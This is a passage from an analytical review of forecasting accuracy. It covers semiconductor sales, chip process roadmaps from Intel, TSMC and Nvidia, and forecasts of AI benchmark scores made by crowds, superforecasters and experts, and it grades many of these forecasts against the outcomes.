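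When memory makes up about 17% of sales, an error of ten percentage points in the memory forecast changes the total by 1.7 points. By 2025 memory was 29% of sales, so the same error would change the total by almost three points.

### Forecasts against results

The table compares forecasts made before or early in each year with the first full-year growth rate from WSTS. It also gives two baselines, one of which assumes that the previous year's growth repeats. The other assumes that sales stay at the previous fourth quarter's level, so the year's total is four times that quarter's sales.

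| Year | Early forecasts | Closest | Last year's growth | Fourth-quarter level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −22% to −3.6% | −6% (IC Insights) | about +3% | −9% | −8.2% |
| 2024 | below 5% to above 20% | 18% (Semiconductor Intelligence), 20.2% (IDC) | −8.2% | +11% | +19.1% |
| 2025 | 6% to 15% | 15% (IDC) | +19.1% | +9% | +25.6% |
| 2026 | 9.5% to 30% | 30% (Semiconductor Intelligence) | +25.6% | +20% | +126.6% (WSTS forecast, December 2026) |

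Bill McClean of IC Insights won the award for 2023, and IDC won it for 2025. For 2024, the forecasts from IDC and Semiconductor Intelligence were each 1.1 percentage points away from the result first reported. WSTS has since revised that year's sales upwards, which puts IDC closer.

For 2025, assuming that chip sales would grow at the same rate as the year before was more accurate than every forecaster's prediction. That assumption was 6.5 percentage points too low, while IDC's forecast was 10.6 points too low. But the method does badly when the market turns, missing by about 11 points in 2023, when sales began to fall, and by 27 points in 2024, when they recovered.

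The fourth-quarter rule is much better at turning points than repeating last year's growth, because a slump or recovery has usually begun before the year starts. Its forecast for 2023 was off by less than one percentage point and would have won the award. It missed by about 8 points in 2024 and 17 in 2025 because sales kept rising during both years. Its average error over the three years was about 9 points, compared with about 15 for repeating last year's growth. It seems the fairer baseline because an analyst can calculate its forecast in early February, while the award is still open.

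The closest forecasts missed by 4.6 points on average, but this doesn't show that professional forecasters are twice as good as the fourth-quarter rule. The award picks the best of many forecasts after the result is known, whereas a client has to choose one in January. *Fearless Chip & System Forecasts For 2025* (LaPedus, 2025) put the consensus for that year at around 11%, which was almost 15 points too low and only slightly better than the fourth-quarter rule.

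Semiconductor Intelligence's record shows that one good year is weak evidence that a forecaster will do well the next. Its forecast of 18% growth for 2024 was one of the two closest. Its 6% forecast for 2025 was at the bottom of the range because it expected AI to grow more slowly, memory prices to moderate, and phones and PCs to do only fairly well. Its 30% forecast for 2026 was at the top of the range and will probably turn out to be the closest.

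In all four years the closest forecast was at or near the optimistic end of the range. Even in 2023, when sales fell, most of the range was too pessimistic. This is partly because an award for accuracy tends to go to the most bullish forecaster in a boom, but forecasters as a group were also too cautious. eeNews Europe's *Future Horizons lifts 2025 forecast for a fragile chip market* reports that the analyst Malcolm Penn admitted he hadn't expected average selling prices to stay strong throughout 2024 and had forecast too little growth in AI that year.

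Some of the caution was reasonable. In *The Chip Insider's Strategic Forecast for 2025*, Hutcheson (2025) notes that annual growth has averaged 6% since 1995, with a range of 70%. He also lists markets that did worse than forecasters expected in 2024, including cars, phones and PCs with AI features. An analyst could have been right to doubt each of these markets and still have forecast too little total growth.

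Gartner's later forecast of 2025 semiconductor revenue was less accurate than its earlier one. Gartner (2024) predicted $717 billion in October 2024, and Gartner (2025) lowered this to $705 billion in February 2025. Gartner's first count of the actual total was $793 billion.

WSTS underestimated chip sales in 2025 even when most of the year's sales were known. Its *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches $1T in 2026* (2025), which took account of the third quarter, raised the growth forecast for 2025 by about seven percentage points to 22%. Sales grew 25.6%, and fourth-quarter sales were 13.6% higher than third-quarter sales, according to SIA's *Global Annual Semiconductor Sales Increase 25.6% to $791.7 Billion in 2025* (2026).

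### The miss of 2026

Early forecasts of growth in chip sales for 2026 fell into two groups. A model based on historical revenue trends gave 9.5% and Future Horizons forecast 12%, while RCD Advisors, WSTS and Semiconductor Intelligence forecast between 23% and 30%. TechInsights' *McClean Report February 2026* (2026) gave 26%. The fourth-quarter rule implied 20%, so the lower forecasts would have been right only if sales had fallen during the year.

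Forecasters then repeatedly raised their estimates of 2026 sales growth. In April, Omdia, another research firm, expected 62.7%, according to Evertiq's *Omdia lifts 2026 semiconductor outlook as AI-driven memory constraints intensify* (2026). In June, WSTS forecast 89.9% in *Global Semiconductor Market Surges Beyond USD 1.5 Trillion in 2026* (2026). Its newest forecast, from December 1, is 126.6%, which would bring sales to $1,803 billion, according to Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026).

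Gartner, which keeps a separate count, raised its forecast for 2026 from $1.3 trillion in April to nearly $1.6 trillion in August, 92% above its figure for 2025. Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026) shows that Gartner also raised its forecast increases for memory over those four months, from 125% to 247% for DRAM and from 234% to 372% for NAND, the memory used for storage.

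A new forecast may repeat an earlier one. In September, Tsai (2026) forecast growth of 109.1% for 2026 in *AI sends the semiconductor market toward US$1.6T*, published by the research arm of the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES. Applying that rate to its 2025 figure of $791.7 billion gives about $1,655 billion. WSTS had already published the same total after the second quarter, when it put actual sales into its June forecast and left its growth assumptions for later quarters unchanged. WSTS reported the growth as 108% because it had revised its 2025 total. DIGITIMES may have reached the figure independently, but averaging the two forecasts would probably count one estimate twice.

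The early forecasts for 2026 were almost certainly too low, although the year isn't over. WSTS's *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026) reports sales of $702 billion in the first half. If second-half sales only matched that, the year's total would still be 76% higher than in 2025. The highest early forecast was 30% growth. For it to come true, second-half sales would have to fall to about $330 billion, less than half the first-half level.

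On the December forecast, even that highest early forecast was 43% below the year's total. The best forecast for 2025 was only 8% below.

Most of the error came from memory chips. WSTS now expects memory sales to rise from $230 billion to $1,023 billion, which accounts for 79% of the increase in the whole market. In autumn 2025 it expected memory to grow by over 30%. If memory grew by 30% to 40%, and all other chips grew as much as WSTS now expects, the market would grow by 35% to 39%. The forecast of 26.3% would be roughly 10 points too low instead of 100.

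The December figures imply that sales of chips other than memory will grow 38%, more than any early forecaster expected for the whole market. Gartner's August forecast for the same chips was 21.9%, so the two series may end the year with rather different growth figures.

Analysts had reason to expect a memory shortage, but not one this severe. According to Omdia, as reported by Evertiq, memory makers concentrated on HBM, which earns more revenue from a smaller volume, and so had less capacity for ordinary memory. A forecaster who counted only the HBM in AI servers would have missed the effect on memory prices for phones and laptops. Expensive memory could also reduce sales of other chips. In early 2026, Intel expected its revenue to fall 11% in one quarter because PC makers couldn't get enough memory.

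### Two years ahead

Most published sales forecasts cover only the current and following year, but a few from early 2024 looked further ahead. TECHCET, which advises the industry on chipmaking materials, forecast growth of 11.5% in 2024, 21% in 2025 and 5.5% in 2026 (Shon-Roy, 2024, *TECHCET Market Outlook*). Another model, from January 2024, projected sales of $645 billion in 2024 and $718 billion in 2025. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) compares that model with actual sales as part of a review of old forecasts by Bajarin's research firm, Creative Strategies.

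TECHCET estimated a steeper fall in 2023 than WSTS did, so the table applies its growth rates to the WSTS total for that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TECHCET, February 2024 | $587bn | $711bn | $750bn |
| January 2024 model | $645bn | $718bn | – |
| WSTS | $630bn | $796bn | $1,803bn (forecast) |

Both forecasts for 2025, made almost two years ahead, were about 10% too low. The consensus of 11% growth, published a year later, was about 12% too low, even though the forecasters knew the 2024 result. A forecast from early 2024 that assumed the long-run average growth of 6% a year would have been 26% too low, so the two-year forecasts were much better.

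TECHCET's forecast of 2025 growth was closer to the result than IDC's winning forecast. TECHCET expected an ordinary recovery that would peak that year and then fade. It was roughly right about the recovery, but the fade didn't happen. WSTS forecasts 2026 sales 2.4 times as high as TECHCET's path implied. TECHCET also forecast sales above $900 billion before the end of the decade. That will almost certainly happen in 2026 and count as a hit, even though the forecast gave readers little idea of when to expect it.

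An accurate total can also hide mistakes about its parts. The January 2024 model was only 2.3% too high for 2024, but memory sales were much higher than forecasters had expected. Bajarin cites a public forecast from late 2023 of about $130 billion in memory sales for 2024; the actual figure was $165 billion. A company that supplied memory factories would have planned badly using that memory forecast, even if it had the right total.

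### AI chips and the spending behind them

The longer forecasts of AI chip revenue missed by much more than the forecasts of total sales. In March 2023, according to Bajarin, one forecaster assumed that companies would build 40 to 60 large models over the next 12 to 24 months and that this would add $10 billion to $15 billion to the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI accelerator. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report March 2025* (2025), Nvidia's chip sales rose by $66 billion in 2024 alone, from $49.6 billion to $115.6 billion. The forecast was probably several times too low, though the comparison is loose because some of those chips went into gaming PCs and many ran models instead of training them.

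The forecaster's method partly explains the error. It counted the models that companies would train and the chips each one would need, but left out the chips that run models for customers afterwards. Bajarin thinks this was the main omission, and that most forecasters also underestimated how much computing AI agents would use.

A longer-range model from June 2023 projected that the market for AI computing chips would grow from $43 billion in 2023 to $125 billion in 2027, or about 31% a year. In 2024, the first full year after the forecast, data-centre chip revenue rose 73%, from $64.8 billion to $112 billion, according to Gartner. Gartner's category is broader, so the dollar figures aren't comparable, but the growth rates suggest that the projected growth was already far too slow by the end of 2024.

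Nvidia's data-centre business took in $75.2 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2026, equal to 60% of the model's forecast for the whole market in 2027. This revenue includes networking equipment and complete systems, but even if only half of it came from AI processors, four such quarters would bring in about $150 billion. That is more than the forecast, and Nvidia isn't the only supplier. The forecast will almost certainly prove too low, though its deadline is more than a year away.

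Forecasts of data-centre spending are harder to judge. A model from May 2024 put the world's capital spending on data centres at $500 billion in 2027, while Creative Strategies now expects seven companies alone to spend $1.18 trillion that year. The older figure looks far too low, but Bajarin notes that "only an outcome proves the old forecast wrong." The new forecast could also be wrong if AI companies cut their budgets in 2027.

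His example from chip packaging includes both a revised forecast and a failed prediction. In August 2023 a forecaster expected the industry's capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging AI accelerators, to reach 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025. The revision came in January 2025, when another model projected that TSMC would pass 80,000 by the end of that year. The earlier forecaster also saw little chance that CoWoS would remain a serious bottleneck after 2024. That prediction failed, because in July 2026 TSMC was still saying that tight packaging capacity limited its customers' growth.

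The errors went in both directions. In one survey, technology executives expected nearly every company to be using AI in production by the end of 2024. Later surveys found that 30% were doing so that year and 39% in 2025. Forecasters could therefore be right about the direction of spending but far too optimistic about how quickly ordinary companies would adopt AI. Much of the spending came from the companies building AI capacity, which bought chips before most of their customers had put AI into regular use.

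Creative Strategies chose which old forecasts to review, and it sells research that argues for large AI markets. A different selection might have included more forecasts that were too high. The company also made the error its review describes. In July 2026 it estimated 2026 DRAM and NAND revenue at $550 billion to $570 billion, although WSTS had forecast memory sales of $804 billion a month earlier and later raised that forecast above $1 trillion. Yet the company's estimate for the whole chip market, $1.79 trillion, almost matches the December WSTS forecast. Unless the two organizations define their categories very differently, the total was close partly because Creative Strategies overestimated sales of other chips.

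### Goldman Sachs and the price of HBM

In February 2025, Gartner forecast HBM revenue of $19.8 billion for that year. In July 2025, Goldman Sachs lowered its estimate of the 2026 market by 13%, from about $51 billion to roughly $44 billion. The lower figure was still more than double Gartner's forecast for 2025.

Goldman expected average HBM prices to fall by a double-digit percentage once new supply reached the market in 2026 and SK Hynix, then the leading HBM maker, lost its power to set prices. Prices for other kinds of memory had fallen this way many times, after makers responded to high prices by expanding at the same time.

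TechSoda's *Grading 7 Semiconductor Predictions 6 Months Later* (2026) marks Goldman's forecast as a miss. Total DRAM revenue rose 81% in the first quarter of 2026, to $97 billion, and SK Hynix reported an operating margin of 72%. Suppliers sold their 2026 capacity in advance under fixed-price contracts of three to five years. Goldman was evidently wrong about pricing power. But the revenue figure doesn't separate HBM from other DRAM, so the evidence doesn't show how far off the $44 billion estimate of the HBM market was.

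The research firm Cortex Advisory graded the seven predictions from late 2025 and counted five as correct, with Goldman's the only miss and one still open. Those it counted as correct included predictions that memory would enter a long boom, that Samsung and Micron would end SK Hynix's dominance in the newest HBM, and that TSMC's capital spending would approach $50 billion in 2026. TSMC has since said it will spend $52 billion to $56 billion, but that plan could still change.

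Five out of six settled predictions is a high hit rate, but Cortex chose the predictions itself, after it could see how most of them were turning out. It says it accepted only predictions with a number and a date, yet the description of the memory boom includes no number. Several of the predictions also depended on continued strong demand for AI memory, so the six count as fewer than six independent tests. A selection with more forecasts of total chip sales would have looked much worse. In the same months, WSTS forecast 2026 sales of $975 billion, a prediction that met Cortex's stated rule, and it now expects nearly twice as much.

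## Forecasts of chip technology and launch dates

A company forecasting its own next chip knows more than an analyst forecasting sales, because it sets and funds the plan and sees the test results first. It can also drop a product that is going badly. But it can't control whether billions of tiny features come out right on each wafer, the disc of silicon that a factory cuts into chips. Outsiders' more limited knowledge may partly explain why the State of AI Report got only three of its eight hardware forecasts fully right.

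Whether a new process is worth running depends largely on its yield, the share of chips that work. A common approximation is:

yield = e^(−A × D₀)

Here A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D₀ is the number of defects per square centimetre. At a defect density of 0.4, the yield is 67% for a 1 cm² laptop chip but 4% for an 8 cm² AI accelerator. Cutting the density to 0.1 raises these yields to 90% and 45%. Makers can still use some faulty large chips by switching off the defective parts, but a process can be ready for laptop chips well before AI accelerators.

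### What "ready" can mean

A new chipmaking process passes through several stages, and a company could call almost any of them the launch. Chip designers get a design kit and later send finished designs to the factory, a step called tape-out. The next stage is risk production, when customers who buy chips get weaker promises about yield. Kevin O'Buckley, who runs Intel's foundry services, describes this stage as freezing the technology and then scaling up from hundreds of units a day to hundreds of thousands (Tom's Hardware, *Intel announces 18A process node has entered risk production*, 2025). Volume production follows, then shipments to computer makers and finally general sale.

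Intel's roadmap term "manufacturing-ready" doesn't clearly match any of these stages. Wccftech's *Intel Ahead of Schedule* took it to mean risk production. Smith (2022), in *Intel Opens D1X-Mod3 Fab Expansion; Moves Up Intel 18A Manufacturing to H2’2024*, warned that Intel's dates were for the earliest production and that products would reach shops later. For Intel's 18A process, almost ten months passed between the announcement of risk production and general sale.

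### Intel's five nodes in four years

By 2021 Intel had fallen behind TSMC after years of manufacturing delays. That July its new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, presented a plan that became known as "five nodes in four years". Intel (2021) said Intel 7 would be in products that year, Intel 4 would be ready for production in the second half of 2022, Intel 3 would follow a year later, and 20A would ramp up in 2024. It described 18A as in development for early 2025. 20A and 18A were the most ambitious because they combined a new type of transistor with power wiring on the back of the chip.

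In February 2022 Intel gave firmer dates, saying 20A would be manufacturing-ready in the first half of 2024 and 18A in the second half, about two to almost three years ahead. An analyst writing for SemiWiki called the roadmap incredibly aggressive but thought Intel was on or ahead of schedule. Smith was more cautious, pointing out that Intel rarely launched anything early in a promised window. He thought customers might not get 18A products until a few months into 2025.

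Intel 7, Intel 4 and Intel 3 all reached products, but 20A did not. In January 2024 Gelsinger told investors that Arrow Lake, a PC processor and the lead product for 20A, would launch that year, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #predictions*. Eight months later, Sell (2024), in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, announced that outside companies would make most of Arrow Lake. Sell, an Intel vice president, said 18A was going well enough for Intel to move its engineers to it early. Intel also expected to save half a billion dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel announces cancellation of 20A process node for Arrow Lake*. Gelsinger's forecast therefore failed, although it covered less than a year. Arrow Lake still went on sale in 2024, so a grader who checked only the product's name would have marked the forecast correct.

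Sell put the defect density of 18A below 0.40, and Tom's Hardware considers anything up to 0.5 good enough for production. Even so, 18A ran late. In early 2025 Intel said on its website that the process was "ready for customer projects" and that the first tape-outs would come in the first half of the year. Intel had just postponed Clearwater Forest, a server processor made on 18A, from 2025 to the first half of 2026, as PC Gamer noted. On April 1, 2025, O'Buckley announced that 18A had entered risk production, according to Intel's *Vision Highlights* (2025). Intel shipped the first 18A laptop processors, known as Panther Lake, by the end of that year. The laptops went on sale on January 27, 2026, according to Intel's *CES 2026*.

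### Two verdicts on one plan

If a node counts once it has at least entered risk production, Intel completed four of the five nodes on time. These were Intel 7, Intel 4, Intel 3 and 18A, which entered risk production about three months before the four years ended in July 2025. Intel has an argument for counting 20A as the fifth. In RCR Wireless News' *Checking in on the Intel five nodes in four years plan*, a spokesperson says the company always viewed 20A as a bridge to 18A. The article answered "Seemingly, yes" to whether Intel had delivered, although 18A hadn't yet entered risk production when it was published.

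If a node counts only when someone can buy a product made on it, the hit rate falls from 80% or 100% to 60%. Three of the five nodes qualified by July 2025, 18A followed about six months after the deadline, and 20A never qualified. Counting a node once it is available for production is closer to Intel's wording, and Tom's Hardware also understood the plan that way. A computer maker planning its next laptop would need the stricter definition.

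Intel's record looks worse on individual dates than on its slogan. If "manufacturing-ready" means risk production, 18A missed the second half of 2024 by about three months, unless it entered that stage well before Intel announced it. Intel's original date of early 2025 was more accurate than the earlier one that replaced it. In its annual report, Intel says it "met—and surpassed" its commitment to deliver a first 18A product by the end of 2025, having shipped three models. That claim is fair, but it doesn't cover the earlier date for readiness.

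Counting nodes also exaggerates how many separate things Intel had to get right. Intel 7 was a new name for the process previously called 10nm Enhanced SuperFin, and it was only months from reaching products when Gelsinger announced the plan. Intel 3 was a refinement of Intel 4, and 18A a refinement of 20A. Intel also changed what it planned to include in a node. In 2022 it still planned to introduce ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines, called High NA, with 18A, but by 2025 it planned to use them first for the next node, 14A.

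The forecast for Intel's 14A process is still open and has two possible deadlines. Shilov (2026) reports in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028* that Intel expects to start high-volume production that year. TechSpot's *Intel's troubled 18A chip process is finally running smoothly* (2026) gives a later schedule for outside customers, with risk production in 2028 and high-volume production in 2029. Grading the forecast fairly requires deciding now whether Intel's own chips are enough. A clear version would be that a computer with a 14A processor is on general sale by December 31, 2028.

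A prediction about "18A yields" also has to name the chip. In July 2026, BlueFin Research Partners suggested in a note cited by TechSpot that the defect density of 18A had probably fallen to about 0.1. In November, *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (Shilov, 2026) reported a yield of 70%. By the formula above, both figures can be right only for a chip of about 3.6 cm², which is large for a laptop processor. They may refer to different chips, or the 70% may exclude chips that work but run too slowly. One of the figures could also be wrong.

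### TSMC and Nvidia

TSMC usually gives dates for volume production, which are easier to check than dates for readiness. In 2020 it promised volume production of 3nm chips in the second half of 2022, and it marked the start with a ceremony on December 29, 2022, two days before the deadline. It promised 2nm production in 2025 and began in the fourth quarter of that year. Both forecasts came true, but a production date is earlier than the date when buyers can get the chips. Apple began selling phones with 3nm chips in September 2023, about nine months after the ceremony.

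A fault in Nvidia's design or in TSMC's factory can delay an Nvidia launch. When Nvidia announced its Blackwell accelerators in March 2024, it said products would be available later that year. In May its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that production shipments would start in the quarter ending in July. Nvidia then had to change a mask, one of the stencils used to print the chip, to improve the yield. It sent out samples that quarter, but production shipments began only in the quarter that started in late October. Huang's forecast was at least three months too early, although the vaguer and less useful one from March came true.

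Nvidia's wording can also make a product sound closer to launch than it is. In January 2026 the company said that Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, was in "full production", but that its partners' Rubin products would not be available until the second half of the year.

| Forecast | Made | Promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 20A manufacturing-ready | February 2022 | First half of 2024 | Intel dropped it in September 2024 |
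| Intel 18A manufacturing-ready | February 2022 | Second half of 2024 | Risk production announced in April 2025 |
| First 18A PC processor | January 2024 | 2025 | Shipped by the end of 2025, on sale in January 2026 |
| TSMC 3nm volume production | 2020 | Second half of 2022 | December 2022 |
| TSMC 2nm volume production | 2022 | 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
| Nvidia Blackwell products | March 2024 | Later in 2024 | Production shipments from the quarter starting in October 2024 |

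Four of these six forecasts came true, if the 18A processor's first shipment counts, each in the last quarter of its promised window. Six well-known cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest treating the final month of a window as the forecast date.

### The shortage that was meant to last into 2024

In April 2022, during a worldwide chip shortage that had begun with the pandemic, Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told CNBC that he expected the shortage to last into 2024. He had earlier estimated 2023, but changed his forecast because the shortage had spread to the equipment that chipmakers need for new factories, which would slow those factories down.

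His reasoning about factories was sensible, but demand fell before they were finished. Two months earlier Intel had noted that PC makers shipped more than 340 million machines in 2021 and said it expected the market to keep growing. Instead, PC and phone makers soon had more chips than they could use, which contributed to the 2023 fall in chip sales.

Gelsinger's forecast, made about twenty months ahead, was wrong for most chips. But it had no resolution criteria, so a generous grader could argue that it came true. Some carmakers were still short of particular chips in 2023, and AI accelerators were scarce in 2024, though for reasons largely unrelated to the shortage he was describing. Intel was seeking American subsidies for new factories at the time, and a long shortage strengthened its case for them.

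### Roadmaps for the whole industry

Besides the companies' own plans, engineers from across the industry publish shared roadmaps that look about 15 years ahead. These are partly forecasts and partly targets, and suppliers of materials and machines use them to see what chipmakers will need. For decades the roadmaps drew on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

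Forecasts of clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, are the best-known failure of this kind of extrapolation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* shows that extending the historical trend gave about 10 GHz by 2010 and 30 GHz later. Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, and ten years later ordinary commercial processors had not doubled that speed. The main obstacle was power, because faster chips ran too hot and smaller transistors leaked more current.

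The industry's own experts were slow to lower their forecasts for clock speeds. The 2005 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) forecast that speeds would rise about 17% a year through 2022, a rate that would increase them almost fivefold in ten years. The 2007 edition lowered the rate to about 8%, which would still slightly more than double speeds in ten years. By 2011 the forecast was down to about 4%.

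Such a miss is hard to grade because the ITRS warned that its numbers were targets and that some needed solutions nobody had found. A missed target can still be useful if it gets people working on the right problem, but some targets may never have been achievable. In Semiconductor Digest, a researcher who worked on insulating materials for the wiring inside chips calls the roadmap's successive revisions in that area "ludicrous". He had argued against those targets at the time, so he isn't a neutral judge.

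The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), the successor to the ITRS, has also postponed a major target, a half-pitch of 8 nanometres, from 2028 to 2033. Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines on a chip. The earlier forecast put the target seven years away, and the newer one, made about four years later, puts it eight years away.

This evidence doesn't establish a hit rate, because people tend to write about a roadmap's most spectacular failures. A fair test would check every number in an old edition at its target date. It would also need to separate short horizons from long ones, since a target two years away usually depends on machines that already exist, while one 15 years away may depend on a material that nobody has made.

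### A hardware argument reviewed after four years

In late 2021 a blogger who writes as Veedrac argued that computing hardware had plenty of room to improve and that AI could therefore keep scaling. Veedrac's reasons were that transistors were still shrinking on trend, that physical limits were further away than people claimed, and that companies could buy more chips if shrinking did stop. Veedrac graded these claims in *The pace of progress, 4 years later*.

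The claim about transistors was the least accurate. TSMC's 3nm generation, which reached products in 2023, made the densest chips only about 35% denser than Apple's M1 from 2020. Doubling every two years would have added about 180% in that time. This comparison overstates the slowdown because the M1 was above the trend when it came out. At the time of the review, 2nm chips were in volume production but not yet in products. Veedrac concluded that density had fallen below trend, though not much further than it often had just before a major new node.

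Much of the shortfall came from SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. Its cells were the same size in N3E, the second version of TSMC's 3nm process, as at 5nm. For the next generation, TSMC and Intel both claim an improvement of a little under 20%. If memory cells stop shrinking while the rest of the chip does not, memory takes up a growing share of the area, and designers have to make the chip larger or include less memory. Veedrac admits missing how important this would be.

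Yet AI hardware improved so quickly that the effect of transistor density was, in the review's phrase, "lost in the noise". Designers devoted more of each chip to the arithmetic that AI models use, and makers added larger stacks of HBM and connected more chips together. Companies also spent far more money, as the original argument had said they could. So the prediction that AI could keep scaling held up for these four years, even though one of the main reasons given for it was weak. A reader who accepted the argument might still have expected too much from each new process node.

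Other parts of Veedrac's forecast were less successful or are still unresolved. Veedrac had hoped for more from new kinds of memory, but there has since been little news about several of them, and Veedrac now thinks that the most ordinary solution to a hardware problem is usually the most likely. DRAM did slightly better than expected, and its density still doubles about once a decade. The possible gains from stacking transistors in layers were still too speculative to judge.

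The most precise forecast in the discussion came from a commenter, jacob_cannell, who gave a 65% chance that standard AI chips would do about ten times as many operations per joule of energy by 2028, and a 10% chance of about a hundred times. Veedrac was more pessimistic. According to an estimate made with the AI model Claude, the gain so far was about 2.9 times for two common number formats, on course for roughly eight times by 2028, just short of ten. But the forecast didn't specify a format, and chips now do more of their work in smaller formats, which need less energy per operation, so counting those operations could change the verdict.

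## Probability forecasts by panels, superforecasters and crowds

Members of a panel or forecasting platform answer the same questions at about the same time, and most give a probability or a range. A grader can therefore compare their forecasts with each other and with a baseline, which isn't possible with annual lists by different authors. Most of the AI questions with known outcomes are about benchmark scores, which are easy to look up, and few are about chips.

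### A contest on benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. He asked forecasters to predict the highest score any AI model would reach on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics contests, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Another was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects. The other two test video recognition and whether a model can still recognise images altered to fool it. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results, for a horizon of about ten months.

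| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were outside the crowd's 90% ranges. The forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely and hadn't expected one above 50% until 2025, according to Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence.

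Google's Minerva model raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%, and the result came out on June 30, 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the official result would have been about 7% and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. The model would have existed either way, so it still seems more useful to judge the forecasts as far too low.

Steinhardt considered whether his forecasters were not very good or not trying hard. The prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range people could enter. He had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit. It still gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would pass 50% by 2026. Eli Lifland, who had forecast the same questions, commented that even without the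 limit he would very probably have put less than 5% on the actual MATH result.

Steinhardt had expected less progress than the crowd did, and he suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done even worse. A mid-2022 survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, supports him. She asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones, including writing a high-school history essay. They expected AI to be years away from writing such an essay, but Cotra and Piper judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 managed it within months. Researchers had done better in her 2016 survey, though they expected too much of robots and game-playing systems and too little of language models.

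The next round of benchmark forecasts was much better. Steinhardt published his on July 17, 2022, almost a year before the deadline, and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH record reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41% chance to that score or lower. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at his 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same date were slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range, although they had an extra month and could read his forecasts.

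Steinhardt also checked whether his reasoning had been right, which few people who grade their own forecasts do. He had correctly expected MMLU scores to rise mainly because models would get larger and better in general. For MATH, he had listed most of the sources of improvement but forgotten that new models would train on more data. The verdict also depended on the contest's rules. The paper that set the MATH record included another method that scored about ten points higher, but the rules excluded its training data.

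### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, at horizons of up to about three years, according to FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025).

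AI progressed faster than either group expected. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best MMLU score | 25.0% | 7.2% |
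| Best QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups' olympiad forecasts would count as misses if scored only as right or wrong, but the experts had a lower (better) log loss, at 2.5 compared with 3.8 for the superforecasters.

With only four questions, these low averages could be partly due to chance. The percentages are presumably the chances that each group gave to a result at least as good as the real one. For a well-calibrated group, they should average about 50% over many questions. If the four outcomes were independent, a well-calibrated group would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, only about one time in a thousand, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25. If all four depended entirely on the general pace of AI, the chances would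 be about one in ten and one in four. The true chances are somewhere in between. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI, but the evidence that the experts were too is weaker.

Experts may have forecast AI better than superforecasters because they expected faster progress and AI sped up, not because they knew more about it. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but that field didn't speed up. Both groups expected too much progress there, and the experts were further off. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

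The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual participants failed to beat two simple baselines, "no change" and a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change baseline but not the trend baseline.

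The Forecasting Research Institute points out that these baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, assuming no change would have been a very poor forecast. A forecaster's average over all subjects can therefore misrepresent how well they predict AI.

One of the tournament's longer-range forecasts already looks wrong. According to Cotra and Piper, both groups predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost around $100 million to $180 million. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training run, completed by 2025, cost $490 million, so costs would have to fall by more than half for the forecast to come true. A reader of Cotra and Piper's article noted that the experts had started much higher but lowered their estimates after discussing the question, which seems to have made them less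 accurate.

### What 421 people expected of 2025

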